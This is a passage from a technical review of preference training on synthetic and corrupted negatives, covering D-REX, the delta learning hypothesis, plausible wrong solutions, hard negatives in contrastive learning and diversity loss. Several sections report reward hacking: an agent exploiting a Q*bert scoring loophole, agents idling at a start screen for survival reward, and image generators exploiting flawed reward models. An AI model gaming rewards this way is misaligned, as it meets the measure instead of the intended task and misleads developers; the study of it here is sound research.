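The mistake rate rises with the noise level ε exactly when b is greater than 1/n, meaning the clone chooses better than chance. This argument gives every mistake equal weight, although one can end a game and another may do no harm. Better support comes from measurements in two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, where average performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

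The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, with one 1,000-step run for each robot task and ten runs for each game. The researchers hid the score and other reward-related parts of the game screen from the reward model. The table compares the best demonstration with the average results of the clone, D-REX, and an agent that earned one point for every step it survived.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | One point per step |
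|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

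D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. These results somewhat overstate its performance, because they come from the best of three training runs per task. On Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

The last column tells us more about what the reward measured. Rewarding survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so survival could account for much of D-REX's gain on those games. D-REX beat the best demonstration on Enduro and Seaquest, where survival could not explain the gain because an agent can keep the game going indefinitely by doing nothing.

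A learned reward can rank unseen behaviour above the demonstrations. Suppose a robot runs at 1 metre per second under full noise, 3 under half noise and 5 with none. A reward proportional to speed fits all the rankings and scores 8 metres per second even higher. But a reward that peaks at 5 fits them equally well, and would make the robot copy the demonstrator. Neural networks trained on such data apparently often continue the trend beyond the demonstrations, at least far enough to be useful.

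### What random noise leaves out

D-REX treats features that are more common in runs with less noise as probably good. This works for skills that noise disrupts, but noise also disrupts habits. If a demonstrator always makes the same pointless detour, random actions will break up the detour, and a reward model trained on the ranking will learn to reward it. The learner can therefore keep a bias towards what is typical of the demonstrator even when it outperforms the demonstrator overall.

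How much this matters depends on whether a demonstrator's mistakes are random or systematic. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for data from many demonstrators of unknown skill. It says that an earlier method, which models poor behaviour as uniformly random action, can't handle systematic errors. D-REX instead uses uniformly random actions to make its negatives, but those negatives also contain no information about which of the demonstrator's regular habits are bad.

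Noisy negatives can also miss a bad strategy that neither the demonstrator nor the noisy clone follows. In many of the games, the reward model gave a small positive reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four 500-step recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below everything else. The published results therefore depend partly on a person noticing the problem and adding negatives to correct it.

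Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their spacing. With three levels, the loss is lowest when the middle one scores exactly halfway between the other two. Levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore lead to the same three rewards as levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise should hardly affect performance. Chen et al. propose measuring how performance falls as noise increases and fitting the reward to that curve.

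The objection applies in full only to a learner that can give each noise level any score. A reward model that scores states could not easily separate runs with 0% and 1% noise, because they would be almost indistinguishable to it. In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues also discarded synthetic pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. The objection is still right that information is lost, and this is true of any corrupted negative, because "better" and "worse" labels don't record how much worse the damage made an output.

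A follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), adds that a very bad policy may do much worse than a random one. Noise would then improve the policy, as the formula above implies when b is below 1/n, and every label would be backwards. The paper proposes degrading the runs more systematically than random actions do.

### Weak answers preferred to weaker ones

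Language models can also learn to write better outputs than the ones they are trained to prefer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between the two outputs in a preference pair, even if the chosen output is no better than what the model already writes. Training the model to imitate the chosen outputs, as supervised fine-tuning does, would not help and might do harm.

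The first experiment used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9 headings per response. The researchers then trained it in several ways on responses with a set number of headings.

| Training | Chosen output | Rejected output | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
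| Imitation | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings brought its heading count down towards three. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the count to 81, with nearly every word a heading. The model can't have been moving towards the chosen responses, because they had fewer headings than its own responses did. The reversed pairs and the equal pairs rule out a general side effect of DPO.

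A rough calculation shows that a small change in the probability of adding a heading can greatly increase the number of headings. Suppose that after each heading the model adds another with a fixed probability. An average of 5.9 headings requires a probability of 85.5%, and an average of 81.1 requires 98.8%. The odds of three headings over two are only 16% higher in the second case. At β = 0.1, after a shift of that size, DPO would assign a probability of just 50.4% to the three-heading response being preferred, so the loss would still push the odds higher. Real responses don't follow such a simple rule, but the same compounding can occur with any feature that a model can repeat.

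Geng and colleagues next tested general ability, using natural negatives. They took UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs written by many models, and removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs with DPO slightly raised its average on eight benchmarks, from 63.9 to 64.5, while training it to imitate the chosen responses cut the average sharply, to 56.1. The 3B model's average also rose slightly with DPO, from 57.8 to 59.0, and fell to 54.0 with imitation.

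In another test, the 8B model learned to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model. Its average rose to 64.3, and fell to 63.2 when the preference was reversed. This experiment can't easily separate quality from typicality under the starting model, because the chosen responses came from greedy decoding and so were both better on average and highly typical of that model. Sharpening might have produced some of the gain. But imitating the same responses should also have sharpened the model, and it lowered the average to 62.7.

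### Matching a much more expensive recipe

The largest test used Tülu 3, an open model with published training data and methods. Its original preference data contained responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the eight-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the response pairs. A Qwen 2.5 model with three billion parameters wrote every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one, with no judge checking the labels.

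The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original preference data raised its average to 63.0, and training on pairs whose chosen responses came from a model averaging 57.5 raised it to 63.4. Even pairs from the 1.5B model and a 0.5B model, which averaged 45.8 and 34.3, raised the starting model's average to 59.3.

The "weak" models are weak on average, but not at every skill. The 3B Qwen model scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, about twice the starting model's 31.2, so the starting model's gain there (to 42.6) could come from imitating a model that was better at mathematics. Imitation is a less likely explanation for the gain from training on pairs from two small Llama models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the better of the two scored 75.7, while the starting model rose from 76.0 to 81.5 after training on their pairs.

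Style may also have contributed to the gains. The largest gain with the Qwen pairs was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges replies to users. The score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, twice the score of the model that wrote the chosen replies. This benchmark accounts for about a third of the average gain across all 11, though the average gain without it would still be about 4.4 points. The tuned model may have become more helpful, or it may have exaggerated features that the judge scores highly, as the earlier model exaggerated headings.

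Geng and colleagues tested which pairs work by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and always preferring the larger model's response. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less once they were about as good as the starting model's own.

A preference pair can make a model worse even when its label is correct. This happened in two pairings, where answers from the 72B model were preferred to answers from the 32B or the 14B model. Both answers in each pair were much better than anything the starting model wrote, and training lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers, a harmful case of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described.

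The method tolerates wrong labels. When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, it agreed with the rule "larger is better" on 80.5% of pairs, so it judged nearly a fifth of the rejected responses to be at least as good as the chosen ones. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly lower than the 63.4 from training on the rule's labels. The recipe also matched the original preference data for a second starting model, OLMo 2. The developers of Olmo 3, its successor, later tuned their model on pairs of this kind.

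### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model in which a student and two teachers are classifiers. Each answers yes or no depending on which side of its flat boundary a data point falls, and is represented by an arrow at right angles to that boundary. For evenly spread data, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%.

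The better teacher supplies the chosen answers and the worse teacher the rejected ones. When they agree, the pair has no effect. Averaged over all the data, training moves the student's arrow along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. Teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% have arrows 54° and 72° from the correct direction, so the difference has a component of cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.28 in that direction. This component is positive whenever the teacher supplying the chosen answers is more accurate, however inaccurate both are.

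The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Write a₀, a₁ and a₂ for the cosines of the angles of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The first steps of training improve the student if

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ · s

where s measures how far the teachers' difference reinforces errors the student already has. Random errors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so s is usually near zero. With an 80% student, 70% and 60% teachers and more than 2,000 dimensions, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs can improve the student.

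The improvement may be tiny. If all the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, the same geometry implies that the student peaks at 80.2%. With endless training it would fall to 57%, because its arrow would end up pointing along the difference, which is mostly error. The theorem therefore explains why a student can learn from two weak teachers and why training must stop in time, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points on real benchmarks.

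Its condition also indicates when corrupted negatives are risky. Two models' errors may be nearly unrelated to the student's, but a script makes the same kinds of change thousands of times. If those changes line up with a fault the student already has, s is no longer small. In the example, improvement fails once s reaches about 16% of its maximum. The changes would line up this way if the student already wrote too many headings and the script removed headings.

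### The features that the degradation changes

Together, these results refute a strong version of the worry, that training on degraded negatives always draws a model towards the centre of the reference outputs. Training can instead move the model in the direction from the worse outputs to the better ones, and past the better ones.

That is good news only if the difference is mainly in quality. Responses from 3B and 1.5B models of the same family differ in knowledge and reasoning but probably share much of their style. The corrupted bread answer is both false and improbable, so a model that extrapolates from such pairs might become more accurate, or it might come to write text even more predictable than the references. Extrapolation therefore doesn't protect against a preference for the typical if the damage changes typicality more consistently than any other feature. One way to try to keep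 such surface differences small is to use negatives with plausible but wrong reasoning.

Few studies compare synthetic negatives with natural ones directly. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does so for critics, models that check a computer-use agent's next click or keystroke before it happens. To make the synthetic negatives, a script corrupts correct recorded actions to imitate mistakes that such agents are known to make, such as typing before the text field is active, clicking a button again after it has responded, clicking the wrong element, or announcing too early that the task is finished.

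They trained one critic on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 of these errors, and another on the same correct actions and 50,000 that GPT-4o had judged to be wrong. Both were tested on 738 actions proposed by a model and labelled by people, so neither could succeed just by recognising a script's edits. The critic trained on rule-made errors was right 60.0% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4o's labels 55.4%, and the untrained model 58.3%. The first critic's lead over the untrained model is only 13 actions and could be chance. Its lead of 34 actions over the other critic is more convincing.

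Wu and colleagues blame wrong labels for the poor result with natural negatives. GPT-4o judged only 62% of the actions in their benchmark correctly, which supports this explanation. The comparison is therefore between corrupted negatives with fairly reliable labels and natural negatives with unreliable ones. Training on the full set of about 310,000 examples brought the critic to 63.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.0%. Unlike the classifiers that Goyal and Durrett tested on summaries, the critic transferred to real errors, probably because the rules here copied errors that agents really make. However, neither training stage used preference pairs, and the critic learned instead to judge single actions and give its reasons.

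Natural negatives can also differ from the chosen outputs in authorship, the cue that misled one of Li and colleagues' reward models. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write like a particular user. For book reviews, the chosen output was the user's own review, and the rejected output was either another user's review or a language model's. Both kinds of negative were natural, because the model-written reviews were ordinary samples, not damaged copies.

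Plain DPO did better with other users' reviews as negatives than with model-written ones on all three measures of similarity to the user's real text. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, it scored 0.360 with other users' reviews and 0.332 with model-written ones. This is consistent with model-written negatives teaching the model to tell human from machine writing, when the task was to distinguish between human writers. With the two selection methods that Jin and colleagues propose, however, model-written negatives gave slightly higher ROUGE-1 scores (0.386 against 0.375 for the better method) and lower scores on METEOR, which also credits matches in meaning.

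Their main experiment shows a clearer contrast. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on users' texts, they ran DPO with the user's text as the chosen output and a sample from the base model as the rejected one. ROUGE-1 fell on three of four tasks, from 0.367 to 0.249 for scientific abstracts. They then drew ten candidates per prompt from a model and paired them so that the chosen candidate shared many more words with the user's text than the rejected one. ROUGE-1 for abstracts rose to 0.448. A model had written both outputs in each pair, so they no longer differed in whether a person or a model wrote them. They used the same measure to select the pairs and score the results, which favours the method, and shared words are an imperfect sign of good writing. Still, the pairs that gave better results had worse chosen outputs, judged against the user's own text, but a more relevant difference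 between chosen and rejected.

### When noticing damage is the missing skill

A model that only detects damage has learned the wrong task for captions and summaries, but detecting damage is a large part of judging generated images. Image generators produce extra limbs, bent tennis rackets and objects that melt into each other, and a reward model that misses these flaws will let training make them more common.

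Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one sound and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. Eight existing reward models scored the sound image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting each tie as half. A widely used aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image in 118 pairs. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, since a racket with a bent frame can still be recognised as a racket.

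Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on four combinations of these rewards, and every combination produced flawed images. Training on HPS, a model of human preferences, also produced garish colours. HPS favoured striking images over ordinary ones and did not penalise flaws.

To remedy this, they built a flaw detector from an unchanged vision-language model, using about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of a question about whether a picture contains unintended flaws. The detector's score is the probability that the model answers "no". It scored the unflawed image higher 80% of the time. Adding this score to HPS during training raised the realism of the generated images from 0.45 to 0.58 on a benchmark that GPT-4o scores, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. With a larger generator, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66 and the aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58.

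The result shows that sensitivity to damage can be useful, since the detector helped because image generators do draw bent rackets. A reward model that had learned to spot swapped words would be useful in the same way only if language models made such swaps. The result doesn't show that corrupted images would teach the same skill, because the flawed images were natural outputs and nobody trained the detector on preference pairs.

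## Do more plausible negatives solve the problem?

If crudely corrupted negatives teach a model to recognise crude damage, developers can try making rejected outputs harder to tell from chosen ones. This removes easy cues such as broken grammar, but it also makes it more likely that a rejected output is actually good.

### Why easy negatives stop teaching

Researchers first studied this trade-off in contrastive learning on images. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers. In training it receives one picture (the anchor), an altered copy of it, such as a crop, and a batch of similarly altered copies of other pictures. It has to pick out the anchor's copy, which is the positive example, and the other copies are the negatives. Alteration itself gives nothing away, because all the candidates have undergone it. Write s⁺ for the similarity score between the anchor and its copy, and sᵢ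 for the score between the anchor and the i-th negative. The loss is

L = −log( exp(s⁺) / ( exp(s⁺) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) ) )

With a single negative, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient that lowers a negative's score equals that negative's share of the sum in the denominator. Suppose the copy scores 9, one negative scores 7 and 99 others score 0. The hard negative has a share of 11.8%, while the 99 easy ones together have 1.1%.

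In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) discarded some of the negatives at every training step, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort photographs using the features the network had learned. Compared with training on all the negatives, training on only the hardest 5% lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while training on only the next-hardest 5% lowered it by 15. Training on the easiest 95% lowered it by about 5 points.

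### When the hardest negatives are good ones

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, give harder negatives more weight instead of discarding the easy ones. Their method weights a negative x⁻ for the anchor x in proportion to

p(x⁻) · exp( κ · s(x, x⁻) )

where p is the distribution of pictures, s is the similarity score and κ sets the hardness. At κ = 0, every picture counts equally. Suppose the anchor shows an oak and the pool holds 1,000 pictures: 950 unrelated ones that score 0, 40 of other trees that score 2, and 10 of other oaks that score 4. The oaks are false negatives. The table gives each group's share of the total weight.

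| κ | Unrelated pictures | Other trees | Other oaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 53.0% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 6.6% | 90.5% |

Moderate weighting quadruples the share of negatives that show other trees, which are the most important pictures for the network to tell apart from oaks. With stronger weighting, most of the negatives are oaks themselves, so the network is mostly trained to separate oaks from other oaks.

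Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for false negatives without labels. If a fraction τ of all pictures belong to the anchor's class, the average of exp(s) over the true negatives is

( average over all pictures − τ · average over the anchor's class ) / (1 − τ)

In the example, τ is 0.01 and the correction lowers the average from 1.79 to 1.26, the exact value for the 990 pictures without oaks. In practice, developers must estimate τ and use altered copies of the anchor in place of other oaks, so the correction is only partial. It still raised accuracy on STL10, an image benchmark, by 4.26%. Robinson and colleagues built the same correction into their weighting but found that raising κ didn't always help. When they used labels to supply real members of the anchor's class, accuracy kept rising with κ until it levelled off.

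Cai and colleagues traced the harm more directly by removing different groups of negatives. In one setting, discarding the hardest 0.1% raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3%. Discarding only the false negatives among them, which belonged to the anchor's class, raised it to 66.4%, whereas discarding only the genuine negatives lowered it to 63.7%. The hardest genuine negatives were useful, and the false ones caused all the harm. Search systems have the same problem with relevant passages that are unlabelled. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that reducing such false negatives raised a score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 81.9 to 84.1.

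### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

Language models also seem to learn more from near misses than from absurd errors. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong ones. They scored each option by the difference between its log-probabilities under the two copies, an explicit version of the reward log(p/q). Mistral-7B's accuracy was 60% before training, 66% after training on correct answers alone, and 81% with both copies. Wrong options from the same question worked best as negatives, but even answers from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano" for a question about compounds, raised accuracy to 70%.

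These were natural negatives, and the training and test options came from the same source, so the second copy may partly have learned how examiners write wrong options. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses how a passage continues, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. A language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so recognising machine writing would have helped.

In mathematics, a program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one, which guards against false negatives. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used such a check to train a model to give convincing reasoning that leads to wrong answers. They call its output Plausible Negative Samples. These are neither damaged copies nor natural negatives, because they trained the model to produce wrong answers.

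They first trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They then trained the generator, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with this reward:

- 1 + λ₁m + λ₂c if the format is sound and the answer is wrong
- λ₂c if the format is sound and the answer is right
- −1 if the format is broken

Here m is the reward model's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and c is a judge model's rating of whether the reasoning is relevant, supports its conclusion, follows the instructions and reads well. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. The format condition prevents the generator from producing a wrong response merely by omitting its answer.

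Di and colleagues used DPO to further train three models that had already undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The chosen outputs were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected ones came from the generator. For comparison, they also tried two other sources of rejected outputs: wrong solutions found by ordinary sampling, and solutions from a generator trained with a judge model's ratings. They also fine-tuned models to imitate wrong reasoning, which earlier work had found useful on unfamiliar tasks. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science.

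| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then imitation of wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO with judge-guided negatives | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| RL, then DPO with plausible negatives | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

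Plausible negatives were the only kind that improved on reinforcement learning in all three models, but the gains were small, at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but its results show gains of only 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. The 2.03 figure equals the 7B model's lead over the version that imitated wrong solutions. The published gains are slightly smaller than those in the table above because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight, an error the table corrects.

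Gains this small could be due to chance. On the 7B model, scores rose by 4.8 points on one science benchmark, ARC, and fell by 3.5 on the other, GPQA. The lead over training with ordinary wrong solutions is larger, at 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points, but on the Llama model it comes entirely from GPQA. After DPO with ordinary wrong solutions, that model scored 21.2% on GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Training may have disrupted how the model presents its answers rather than reduced its knowledge.

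The chosen solutions and the plausible negatives also differed in authorship. For the Llama model, which showed the smallest gain, Llama wrote every chosen solution and a Qwen model wrote every rejected one, so a learner could have succeeded by telling the two model families apart.

### A wrong solution that outscored the right one

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a correct solution +3.21, an ordinary wrong one −3.13, and a plausible wrong one +3.34. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the plausible solution a 53% chance of being better than the correct one, and the ordinary wrong solution only a 0.2% chance. If the reward model trained on each wrong solution paired with the correct one, the pair with the plausible solution would have about 300 times the effect of the other. In DPO, all pairs start with equal weight, so such a difference appears only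 as training proceeds.

The same reward model had correctly ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs of sampled solutions, but it ranked only 81.37% correctly on pairs built from a separate benchmark, MATH-500. The higher figure therefore reflects how easy ordinary mistakes are to detect more than how well the model understands mathematics.

However, the generator had been trained to score well with this same reward model. The example shows that this reward model can be fooled, but not that a mathematician, or a reward model not used in the generator's training, would be. Di and colleagues also report that the plausible negatives score much closer to correct solutions than ordinary mistakes do, but they measured this with the same reward model, so the comparison has the same weakness. The signal was also fragile. When they used exact scores instead of rounding them into coarse steps, the generator exploited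 small differences and its negatives were less useful for training.

A further experiment shows that false negatives can hurt performance. Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that the generator's answers be wrong, then used its output to train the 7B model without prior reinforcement learning. The model's average on the five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement in place, training raised it to 34.5.

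Even with the requirement, the generator can receive its highest reward for a perfect solution if the answer key is wrong or the checker rejects a correct answer written in an unusual way. Di and colleagues include both faults among their error categories, which suggests that they expected some such faults.

### How bad should the rejected output be?

For open-ended instructions, no program can check the label, and the best negatives seem to be clearly worse than the chosen outputs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, so all the rejected outputs were natural negatives. They scored the responses with an existing reward model and kept seven per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest the mean score μ and one and two standard deviations σ above and below it. They then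 trained each of four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions.

The best results came from choosing a response at μ + 2σ or the maximum, and rejecting one at μ − 2σ. If scores follow a bell curve, about five of 200 responses fall below μ − 2σ, so the most effective negative was bad but not the worst available. With μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than with the usual practice of pairing the best and worst of a few samples. When the rejected response was at μ + σ instead, the win rate was 34.63%.

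Pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao, Ye and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may well be conspicuously broken, for example by repeating itself, and so easy to reject for reasons that rarely matter. At the other extreme, a response at μ + σ is better than most of what the model writes, so ranking it below the best response relies on the reward model to make a fine distinction.

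Exactly how far below the mean the rejected sample falls may not matter much. Their practical recipe, which rejects the worst of five random samples, worked as well, though on a bell curve that sample averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

*SeaPO* (2025) found something similar with corrupted negatives, which it made by having a language model rewrite responses to contain errors of different severity. Training worked best with errors the paper grades "Major", meaning recognisable ones.

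In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs of ordinary preference data by how badly a model trained on other pairs predicted their labels. Dropping the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs improved all four models they tried. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% instead did not improve results, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause.

But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. And when two outputs are equally good, neither label is right. The test therefore doesn't rule out many false negatives. Gao and colleagues blame the models' limited capacity, and a comparison of model sizes is better evidence for that. A 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs and a 14B model with the easiest 81%.

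### Controlling what differs

A developer can also choose exactly how a negative differs from the reference output. *MARD* (2026), which trains a model to predict drug interactions, does this most strictly. Its hard negatives keep the reasoning text identical and change only the final structured answer, so style, length and fluency can't reveal the label. But if the reasoning still supports the original answer, a model can identify the negative from the mismatch without knowing any pharmacology.

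*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* sets a quota for each kind of error. The task is to extract statements that two accounts of the same events agree on, statements they conflict on, and statements found in only one. For conflicting statements, the target is 45% replacements, 40% additions and 15% omissions. The pipeline takes replacements from the same two accounts, for example by presenting an agreeing pair as a conflicting one, so that a wrong item doesn't look out of place.

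These quotas only partly remove length as a cue. A rule that always preferred the shorter list of conflicts would be right on the additions, wrong on the omissions and right half the time on the replacements, which makes it right 62.5% of the time overall. For agreeing statements, the targets are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the same rule would be right half the time. DPO raised scores on agreeing statements in all four models tested but lowered them on conflicting ones in three. In the largest, an 8B model, the score on conflicts fell from 22.7 to 18.6, while fine-tuning on the correct extractions raised it to 50.8. The length cue may have contributed to the lower scores on conflicts, but the two tasks differ in other ways, and the paper instead suggests that pairs differing in only a few items give a weak signal.

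*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method meant to cancel the effects of style differences without removing the differences themselves. The rejected outputs are the model's own responses after it has read new material. On one dataset, they were longer than the chosen ones in at least 98% of pairs. Some of these responses are factually right, which makes them false negatives, rejected only for their style. The method reverses those pairs and gives them a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of rejected responses that are wrong. If 75 responses in 100 are wrong, each of the other 25 counts three times, so training pushes equally for and against the model's style. In one comparison, plain DPO did worse than no preference tuning on all three models, and the balanced version did better. However, the method requires a way to tell which responses are factually right.

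### Checkable answers and open-ended writing

Suppose again that A and D are equally good answers, and that A makes up 500 of 1,000 reference outputs and D makes up 50. A skilled generator, asked for a plausible but inferior alternative, turns A into D one time in ten and D into A equally often. A is then the preferred output in 50 of the 55 pairs that contain both. This is the same ten-to-one advantage A had with random swaps, even though the rejected outputs in these pairs are fluent and sound. A checker that discards correct answers from the negatives would remove all 55 pairs, so D would no longer be penalized for being rare.

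Plausible negatives are therefore most useful where a checker exists, but the checker usually checks only the final answer. *FAPO* (2025) found that about 30% of the correct answers in a reinforcement learning run on mathematics came from flawed reasoning, and this share stayed steady during the run. Such solutions would be the chosen responses in preference pairs.

Judging single steps brings back the problem of unusual but sound answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes hard negatives by taking a later step from a solution and labelling it a wrong next step. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, stating the root before the intermediate simplifications counts as an error. The step may be true, and a strong student might well take it, but it is labelled wrong because it comes earlier than expected.

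In open-ended writing, an output can also be wrong for one prompt and right for another. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) argues that training on one-way pairs makes failed outputs less likely even for prompts they would satisfy. It adds reversed pairs, in which the failed output is preferred for a prompt describing what it did achieve. Ordinary DPO raised the average response length on an instruction-following benchmark from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 when training included the reversed pairs. The method needs prompts with explicit requirements.

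When a developer asks a model for a villain's name that is plausible but worse than the one a novelist chose, the label depends on which name came from the novelist. That label becomes less reliable as the generator improves, because the generated name may be just as good. Asking for a plainly bad name makes the label more reliable, but it also brings back the cues that plausible negatives were meant to remove.

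## How much of the diversity lost in preference tuning can be traced to corrupted negatives?

The share of lost diversity that corrupted negatives cause is unknown, because no published study appears to have trained a model on them and then measured both the variety and the quality of its output. Some studies of other preference data narrow the possibilities by measuring how much variety a model loses at each stage of training. In Olmo 3, the best-documented case, most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which uses no negatives.

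### What counts as variety

Researchers usually sample several outputs for one prompt and measure how much they differ. The simplest measures count distinct phrases. If a sample contains T phrases of a given length, U of them distinct, and the model's vocabulary has V entries, one version is

U / ( V · ( 1 − ( (V − 1) / V )^T ) )

The denominator is the average number of distinct items in T random draws from V equally likely items. It corrects for output length, since longer outputs contain more phrases.

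Other measures compare meanings. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers, e, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding distance is then

D = 1 − average of cos( eᵢ, eⱼ ) over all pairs of outputs

It is 0 if all the lists point the same way and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The same cosines give an effective number of modes, called the Vendi Score. For K outputs, it uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the table of cosines divided by K:

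exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

If the outputs fall into groups, with outputs identical within a group and completely dissimilar across groups, the eigenvalues are each group's share of the outputs. Sixteen stories split evenly between two plots score 2. If fifteen share a plot and one has a different plot, the score is 1.26.

A related measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs match. For the four good answers with shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, it is 0.365, and its inverse gives an effective number of 2.7 answers. The sharpening from log p lowers that number to 1.9 at β = 1 and to barely above 1 at β = 0.1.

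These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories by an untuned model with stories by a tuned version. The distinct-phrase measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the tuned model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. Embedding distance can also miss disagreement, since an essay for the death penalty and one against it may lie close together. On questions about contested values, embedding distance fell by 78% for one tuned model, yet a classifier trained to spot contradictions found more contradiction than agreement among the model's answers.

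In other settings the measures agree. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, during reinforcement learning, a model's uncertainty about its next token had a correlation of 0.89 with the variety of its phrases.

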